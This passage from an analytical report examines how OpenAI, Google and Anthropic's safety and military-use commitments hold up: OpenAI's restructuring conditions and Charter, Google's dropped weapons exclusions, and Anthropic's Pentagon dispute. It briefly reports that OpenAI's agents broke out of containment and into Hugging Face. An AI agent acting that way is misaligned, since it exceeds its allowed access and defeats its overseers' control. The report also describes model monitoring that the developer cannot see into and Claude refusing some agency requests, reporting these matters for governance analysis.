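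| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | The attorneys general; possibly stockholders, because the rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| Model releases | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release | The nonprofit, under a contract with the company; the attorneys general |
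| OpenAI Charter | The company publishes it as the principles it will use to carry out the mission | The attorneys general |
| Changes to the mission | The nonprofit must approve them in writing and give California 21 days' notice first | The nonprofit; the attorneys general |
| Progress reports | The company publishes one at least once a year | The attorneys general |

Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to it, so a user, an employee or a campaign group would have to persuade the attorney general to act. The memorandum sets no penalties. Ending it requires the written consent of both sides, so OpenAI cannot withdraw alone, but a future attorney general could agree to release the company.

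Several conditions are weaker than they appear. The attorney general has three weeks after receiving notice to examine a new mission, at the nonprofit's expense, and perhaps go to court, but cannot veto it. OpenAI must also give notice of changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, but it doesn't need consent. The nonprofit's control over directors depends on a special class of stock, which the nonprofit's board can decide to give up. Other stockholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

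OpenAI's rule on safety decisions is unusually strict for a public benefit corporation. Suppose a finished model is worryingly good at finding flaws in software, and another month of tests would cost $300 million in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the money against the danger, but OpenAI's directors may not count it as a loss to stockholders.

The directors could still give financial reasons for a decision, because the mission needs funding. A director might say that sales would pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. The Charter partly supports this argument, since it commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge. An attorney general trying to show that the directors' real motive was profit would need records of what they said. Not For Private Gain therefore asked the attorneys general to require the committee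 to document its reasons when it makes each important decision.

It is also unclear which decisions count as matters of safety and security. The rule clearly covers approving a model's release, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that it does not explicitly cover lobbying against a safety law, even though such lobbying could affect public safety more than a single release. A September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the nonprofit and the company set out some of the committee's powers, and OpenAI has published neither document.

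### The Safety and Security Committee's record

The best available evidence of the committee's work is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", he said, as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026). He said the committee had also held up releases on many other occasions by requesting more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

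Delaying a nearly finished product costs a company sales and can help its competitors, so these delays probably show constraint. Kolter was also under oath. But the public does not know which models he meant, what was wrong with them, or how long the delays lasted. The committee had its powers before the restructuring, so the delays may not result from the 2025 conditions. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays that did the business little harm.

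Critics doubt that a few part-time directors can oversee thousands of employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to run its grant programmes. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit does not have to do itself, but the critics thought his description left out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company.

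Under the California memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee were short of staff, the nonprofit would therefore be largely at fault, since it could demand more.

The committee's role in OpenAI's most serious safety failure is unknown. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain them. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. California later sued both the nonprofit and the company over the attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

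In September 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, still dated from April 2025 and did not mention that the committee could stop a release. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a set of grades that critics published a year after the restructuring, also faults the company for dissolving four safety teams in roughly two years. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the research that two of the dissolved teams had done, and that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety.

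### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring took effect, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to the mission, but when they act as company directors they must also consider stockholders on everything except safety and security. Those who serve on both boards have to supervise decisions they helped make.

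The conditions gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run financial companies that are OpenAI customers, to the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board alone. California's text requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board. Even the critics, however, accept that Christiano's appointment met the condition.

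Two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are now free of the conflict. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI made the appointment for publicity, because it came during the uproar over Hugging Face. But Christiano has the kind of expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for in 2025. The two directors can raise objections and inform the other nine, but cannot outvote them.

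The same critics use documents from the 2026 trial to allege a pattern of self-dealing. Two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held personal stakes. Altman's holdings in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion. These interests make it harder to rely on the condition that most of the company's directors be independent, because the board itself decides which outside interests could compromise a director's judgement. They do not prove that OpenAI paid too much or chose the wrong supplier.

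The annual report is the easiest condition to check. Delaware law does not require a public report, so the requirement comes from the attorneys general. The memorandum gives no date for the first report. Not For Private Gain expected it around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. The group had found no report by September, and none appears to have come out by the start of December.

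Not For Private Gain went through 20 commitments one by one in September 2026, before Christiano's appointment:

| Assessment | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Publishing the Charter; the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; training on directors' duties |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
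| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the nonprofit; independent directors |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Governance committees; the second nonprofit-only director; the annual report |

The coalition did not find a definite breach, but the conditions it could confirm are mostly about documents and formal powers. It had doubts about how people use those powers, which outsiders can rarely observe.

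OpenAI has answered its critics mainly in general terms. In April 2026 Altman wrote that it was "very fair to critique us on every decision", and that the company would make mistakes but correct them quickly.

### "Safely" and the mission statement

In early 2026 several publications reported that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission. Gioino (2026) wrote that the company had dropped "all safety language" when it restructured, and Claims Journal (2026) carried an essay by the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim on the deletion of the word "safely". The change was to the mission statement in the nonprofit's annual tax filing. In earlier filings, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", without needing to generate a financial return. The later version mentioned only ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

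The deletion is real, but OpenAI had already stated its mission in almost the same words in its 2018 Charter, and put its promises about safety in the paragraphs that followed. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the tax filing, determines its legal purpose, and OpenAI promised California that the restructuring would leave that purpose unchanged. Delaware's attorney general describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

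Critics disagree about how much the deletion matters. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts it against the company, while Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant with its promise to keep the mission unchanged. The second view is closer to the legal position. A court would look first at the certificate and the restructuring conditions, and the duty to consider only the mission on safety matters does not depend on the tax filing. Still, donors and the public could learn something about OpenAI's priorities from the deleted words, and the company faced few consequences for removing them beyond some bad press.

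### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The statement is mostly about giving many people access to AI and preparing society for the risks. It does not contain the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first.

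In the passage closest to the old clause, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This goes beyond the old clause in one respect, because it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead. But it is a forecast, not a commitment. Altman did not say who would decide that such a period had begun, and OpenAI could work with a rival on safety while still competing with it.

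OpenAI did not withdraw its 2018 Charter when it published the new principles. The Charter was still on its website in August 2026, with the stop-and-assist clause intact, and Not For Private Gain confirmed this in September. Taking it down would have broken the restructuring conditions. Press coverage nevertheless treated the new principles as a replacement for the Charter. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) called them an update and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

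OpenAI therefore has two sets of published principles, and only one of them contains the promise. In a policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its five new principles guide its work. Under the conditions, however, the principles the company will use to carry out its mission are those in the Charter. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to a Financial Times report that Not For Private Gain quotes.

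An attorney general could probably force OpenAI to keep publishing the Charter, but would find it much harder to make the company act on the stop-and-assist clause. The clause is not in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally, according to Not For Private Gain. California's memorandum requires OpenAI to publish the Charter and describes its contents as principles that the company "will use". A lawyer could argue that ignoring one of them breaks this promise. OpenAI could reply that it agreed to use the principles as a whole, and that these include staying at the cutting edge. It is also unclear from the memorandum whether OpenAI could edit the Charter, since the duty to give notice covers the mission but not the principles.

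These uncertainties matter more as the event the clause describes gets closer. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, OpenAI's closest rivals may well have had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, which is the Charter's example of a trigger. Because the clause has undefined terms, OpenAI could still argue that no rival qualified. It has not explained how it would decide, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to say in its first annual report whether it still stands by the promise.

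In the new principles, Altman also promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". His one example was that OpenAI might at times have to trade some of its users' freedom for more resilience. He did not mention that he had left out the stop-and-assist clause.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI once had a more enforceable limit on what it could do with AGI. Its contract gave Microsoft rights to its technology but excluded AGI, and OpenAI had said its board would decide when it had achieved AGI. This left the nonprofit free to keep AGI off the market if it thought that was best for humanity. Altman told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

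The exclusion also served OpenAI's commercial interests. Microsoft had paid billions of dollars for access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could in theory end that access for future systems by declaring that it had built AGI. OpenAI could therefore have made such a declaration because it sincerely believed it or because it wanted better terms.

OpenAI and Microsoft removed the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's rights when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under the new agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models ran until 2032 and covered models built after AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. These changes made it harder for OpenAI to use the declaration as a bargaining tool, but they also ended the nonprofit's contractual ability to withhold AGI from its largest commercial partner.

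Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", but accepted that nonprofit control of AGI would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to list on the stock market. The nonprofit's committee can still halt a release, but only on safety and security grounds. If the nonprofit believed that an AGI was safe but that selling it would concentrate too much power in a few companies, it would have to rely on its authority to replace the company's directors, most of whom also sit on the nonprofit's board.

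The contract had bound both companies, so Microsoft could not have ignored the exclusion. But the nonprofit's beneficiaries were not a party to the contract, so the two companies could agree to drop the exclusion once both preferred different terms. The restructuring conditions did not restore it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. He left the board in 2018 after the other founders refused him control. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had abandoned the founding mission and enriched themselves from a charity. He also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had helped them. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company, and order the defendants to pay the nonprofit as much as $150 billion.

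OpenAI replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit subsidiary, that his donations carried no conditions, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023. It said it needed the new structure to keep up in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

The case depended on whether Musk had sued within the three years allowed for a claim of breach of charitable trust. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profit. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to settle the question before trial because it involved disputed facts, Daily Journal reported.

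On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyers announced an appeal, which the judge suggested would be hard to win, according to Fortune (2026). Appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped in a breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff should count against him. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity,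 but the jury had endorsed neither claim.

The ruling shows one difficulty in enforcing a founding promise through a private lawsuit. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages, over about eight years. A donor who sues at the first stage may have little harm to show, but may be too late if they wait until the change is obvious. The attorneys general did not have this problem in 2025, because they were reviewing a transaction OpenAI had not yet completed. Their agreement with OpenAI does not affect other lawsuits, so neither the restructuring conditions nor the verdict settled whether the company's earlier changes were lawful.

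## 2025–2026: Google drops its weapons and surveillance exclusions

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance, that it had promised in 2018 not to pursue. Management could do this without a vote. Five months later Google signed a contract to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon. In February 2026 it pulled out of a contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, but in April it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work.

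### The text before and after

The old version of Google's *AI Principles* kept the objectives and exclusions from the original 2018 announcement but added a closing warning that "this list may evolve". The new version has three headings, on innovation, responsibility and collaboration, and no list of exclusions.

| Subject | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Google proceeds where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Google proceeds where likely benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
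| Weapons | Nothing whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No mention |
| Surveillance | Nothing that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | Nothing whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" those principles, users' goals and social responsibility |
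| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

Google removed the categories of use that it had ruled out whatever their benefits, but hardly changed its test of benefits against risks. Suppose an ally under attack wanted software to choose artillery targets. The old text required a reviewer who classed the software as a weapon to refuse it, however just the cause. Under the new text, the reviewer could reasonably approve it after weighing the lives it might save against the civilians it might endanger.

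The new clause on human rights is mainly about procedure, so a company can carry out due diligence, find a serious problem and still go ahead. The clause also puts users' goals beside international law without ranking them, although an army's goals may conflict with the law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the reference to human rights "almost meaningless". In *Responsible AI*, the blog post announcing the change, Google made a firmer promise that its work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, but it did not put those words in the Principles. The weaker clause was still there in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles* (2026).

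### Google's reasons and the objections

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote the post with James Manyika, a senior vice president. They argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology as pervasive as mobile phones, and that governments and international bodies had since published standards for companies to follow. They also described a "global competition" for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

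The argument about technology has some merit. The weapons exclusion depended on a technology's principal purpose, and a model that can draft emails and analyse intelligence has no single purpose. But Google could have solved this by excluding particular uses, as usage policies do. Competition between states is a reason to work with democratic governments, which the old Principles already allowed, but it is a weaker reason to drop a promise to avoid surveillance that violates international norms. The common standards also don't cover everything that Google's exclusions did. NYU Stern pointed out that the EU's AI Act does not cover military applications.

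Google may also have wanted to please Donald Trump's new administration. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the revision came weeks after Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, attended Trump's inauguration. The timing does not establish that motive. When reporters asked about the deleted promises, a spokesperson referred them to the blog post, which did not mention those promises.

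Amnesty International's *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025) called for binding regulation and dismissed the industry's "facade of self-regulation". Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who later resigned, objected that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it cannot talk itself out of it later. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he recounts that Hassabis told employees the principles had not changed. Hassabis may have meant the test of benefits and risks, which had survived, but his statement was wrong about the document as a whole.

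### Gemini at the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Google also agreed to brief officials on adversaries' use of AI and to lead seminars on responsible AI. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

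The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service powered by Gemini, in December 2025. In January 2026 Hassabis told staff that Google was "leaning more" into national security work, according to Claw Times's summary of a Business Insider report. In March Google deployed Gemini agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, on unclassified systems for the Pentagon's three million personnel. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* describes these steps and calls each one defensible on its own.

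The agreement for classified work became public on 28 April 2026. The Information, a technology news site, reported that it allowed "any lawful government purpose". This is an "any lawful use" term, and classified networks handle mission planning and weapons targeting. The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters summary of the main terms:

- The parties agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", two purposes: domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The clause ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control".
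- Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The restriction is weak even as written. Contracts normally use "shall not" or "must not" for a prohibition, whereas "should not" expresses an expectation. "Domestic" leaves out people in other countries, and the quoted text does not define "appropriate". The human oversight condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the clause allows mass surveillance of Americans as long as humans supervise it. Under Google's 2018 exclusions, by contrast, human supervision would not have made a weapon acceptable.

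Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that the clause places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. They added that agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, so limiting use to lawful purposes would not prevent a form of mass surveillance. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI read the terms as obliging Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. OpenAI, by comparison, said it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

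Google has not published the agreement. The Information relied on one unnamed person, and Reuters could not verify the report. A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner, according to *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google told the newspaper that it remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, which closely matches the reported clause. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the classified agreement. The earlier Google documents it received contain no section on oversight, but they cannot show what Google negotiated in April.

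Google called the arrangement "a responsible approach to supporting national security" because it was giving the Pentagon access to commercial models on industry-standard terms. It said the work included logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. Pentagon officials said they did not want mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but would not let private companies have the final say over how the military used their products.

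Google will struggle to check any of this, because classified networks are cut off from the public internet and the company cannot see what users ask or what they do with the answers. It accepted a similar position in Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel.

### The drone-swarm contest

Two months before the classified agreement, Google withdrew from a Pentagon contest for technology much closer to a weapon. The contest offered $100 million in prizes for systems that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google's proposal was among the successful submissions, but on 11 February 2026 the company told the government it would not continue, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg saw internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review.

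Google's official reason for withdrawing was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said that the company wanted to focus on projects where its models are most effective, and did not answer questions about the review. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report, adds that several employees on the project were disappointed, so Google had people who wanted to do the work, although it may have preferred to use them elsewhere.

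Google's withdrawal is fairly good evidence of constraint. Google had bid for the work, it held an ethics review according to its internal records, and OpenAI, Palantir and xAI were among the companies picked to compete. The prize money was trivial for Google, but winning could have led to much larger contracts. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included $54.6 billion for the autonomous warfare group that jointly runs the contest. However, the records as reported show only that Google withdrew after the review, not what the reviewers concluded.

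If the review did decide the matter, the reviewers may have applied one of several rules:

- An unpublished ban on weapons work could have survived the deletion of the public one. It would be odd, though, for a firm ban to stop the project only after Google had submitted a proposal.
- The reviewers could have applied the new Principles. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, told staff that the "north star" of such reviews was whether benefits substantially exceed risks. In its February 2025 post Google also said it would consider whether a project needed custom development, as this one probably did.
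- DeepMind had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and ended with "launch to termination".

The second explanation best fits what Google has said. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that giving the Pentagon access to existing models stops short of building custom ones for it. The 2018 Principles already made this distinction, so Google kept part of its old approach after dropping the list. But outsiders cannot hold Google to a standard it applies in private and does not acknowledge.

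Turner welcomed the withdrawal as a sign that the ethics review sometimes works, but he questioned how Google could apply the same test to the classified agreement. Reviewers can't weigh benefits against risks unless they know what the customer will do. They could recognise a drone contest from its description, but the Pentagon does not have to tell Google whether it uses Gemini to select targets. Google has not published an assessment of the agreement as a whole, although it could reply that it made one.

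### The staff letter

On 27 April 2026, the day before news of the classified agreement broke, more than 580 employees wrote to Pichai urging him to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The number of signatories soon passed 600. The Next Web reported that they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and that about a third of signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

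In 2018 about 4,000 people signed the letter against Project Maven, and Google let that contract expire. In 2026 Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so. One DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan in early May that the 2026 letter had about a thousand signatures, but that many colleagues had not heard of the agreement because Google never clearly announced it.

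Turner had been trying to prevent the agreement since February. He organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, that drew about 250 signatures, and sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Hassabis asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an assessment. Senior managers assured him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

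The campaign may have had some effect on the Pentagon. Dean and other Google employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon for punishing it after it refused similar terms. The New York Times, as quoted by Turner, reported that the brief and the memory of 2018 made some officials reluctant to rely on Google. The Pentagon still signed the deal with Google. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, did not want it to depend on just one supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

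Several things had changed since 2018:

- Refusing had become riskier. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that could cost Google far more business than the $9 million Maven contract. A federal judge overturned the label in August, but Google could not have counted on that in April.
- OpenAI and xAI had already accepted "any lawful use" terms, so Google was not setting a precedent.
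- Layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' bargaining position, according to Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven. She added that companies hope AI may replace some engineers.
- The Maven protest built up over about three months while the contract was running. The 2026 letter reached Pichai one day before the agreement became public.

The deletion of the exclusions probably mattered less than employees' loss of bargaining power. The Maven protesters had won without any such rule because Google feared losing them. Turner thought that by 2026 Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, and that only a few people who were hard to replace, such as Dean, could change Pichai's mind. There is no public sign that any of them threatened to leave before Google signed.

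Some staff left afterwards. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reported in June that a director who worked on Android security had resigned. Turner also left, as did Dean in August, though Dean did not publicly link his decision to the agreement. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who had objected to Nimbus, resigned in October over Google's military contracts. British DeepMind workers had voted in May to unionise, according to Fortune's *DeepMind* news page. None of these reports suggests that Google has changed the agreement in response.

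### Whether the old rule delayed military work

The 2018 exclusions were not meant to keep Google out of the military market. While they were in force, Google won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract in December 2022 and supplied Israel's defence ministry through Nimbus.

It is also doubtful that deleting the list won Google the July 2025 contract. Anthropic signed a similar contract the same month while keeping its own restrictions on weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon was only then beginning to buy advanced language models directly from their developers, so Google could hardly have sold its own much earlier. Even the April 2026 agreement might have been allowed under the old text, because Google could have argued that injuring people was not Gemini's principal purpose. It would have had more trouble explaining how it could promise not to deploy AI for the listed uses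 on networks it could not monitor.

The drone contest is better evidence that the list had an effect. Google submitted its proposal less than a year after deleting the weapons exclusion, and no comparable bid from the years when the exclusion applied appears to have become public. The ban probably stopped some proposals before they reached a customer, but fear of another staff revolt could have done the same. Beatrice Nolan attributes Google's wariness of defence projects after 2018 to the Maven backlash, and the officials who doubted Google in 2026 remembered the protest rather than the Principles.

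The rule therefore probably delayed a narrow class of work, mainly custom systems for weapons and targeting, and even there its effect is hard to separate from that of the staff pressure that produced it. For most other military business, the rule matched what Google was already willing to sell.

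## 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI negotiate limits with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for all lawful purposes, insisting on keeping limits on two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and by the end of September it had won in one court and lost in another. The lawsuits produced emails, memos and sworn statements from both sides, so this refusal is much better documented than Google's withdrawal from the drone contest.

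### Anthropic's terms for military users

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, when Anthropic first granted some of them exemptions from its usage policy. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how these models differ from the commercial ones.

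| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, and it refuses some requests | Anthropic tailors separate models to national security users |
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot intervene |
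| Usage policy | The full list of restrictions | Fewer restrictions, but no mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare |

By January 2026 the military terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. In 2024 Anthropic had said that its restrictions on malicious cyber operations would still apply to the agencies it exempted. The company had clearly moved towards what its customer wanted, though it might distinguish a lawful attack on an enemy's network from a malicious one. The two remaining limits had been in the military terms from the start.

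Both limits were narrow. The first protected only Americans, so the Pentagon could still use Claude for mass surveillance of people in other countries. The second, on a natural reading, let Claude suggest targets as long as a person decided whether to strike. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave an example of fully autonomous use in which Claude identifies an object as a military target, determines that the criteria for an attack are satisfied, and launches the weapon.

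Lin found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts or otherwise directly see how the Pentagon used its models. Once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. To change anything, it would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before deciding whether to install it. If an analyst had used Claude to track thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor, a leak or the press.

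A model's training can restrict a customer even when the contract doesn't. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude, which it was using in the commercial version, refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The appeals court later cited such refusals as a reason for the Pentagon to worry. They were unrelated to the two limits in dispute, but they showed that Anthropic's training choices could affect government work.

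### From the January order to the ban

Anthropic had much government business to lose. In July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August it agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government. It also had a Top Secret facility clearance, which had taken 18 months of vetting.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for its own staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services. Any developer that wanted to sell to the Pentagon would have to give up its usage policy or persuade Hegseth to make an exception.

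Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its remaining restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept those two.

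The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by American forces on 3 January complicated the talks. Media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. The government did not dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action, that Anthropic had no objection to how the Pentagon had used Claude.

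Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defence. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it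 wanted.

The government acted the next day, and went well beyond cancelling a contract.

| Measure | What it did | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for some to phase it out | The California court ruled against it |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Forbade companies that do business with the military to do any business with Anthropic | The California court ruled against it |
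| Designation under section 3252, a 2011 procurement law | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | The California court set it aside |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

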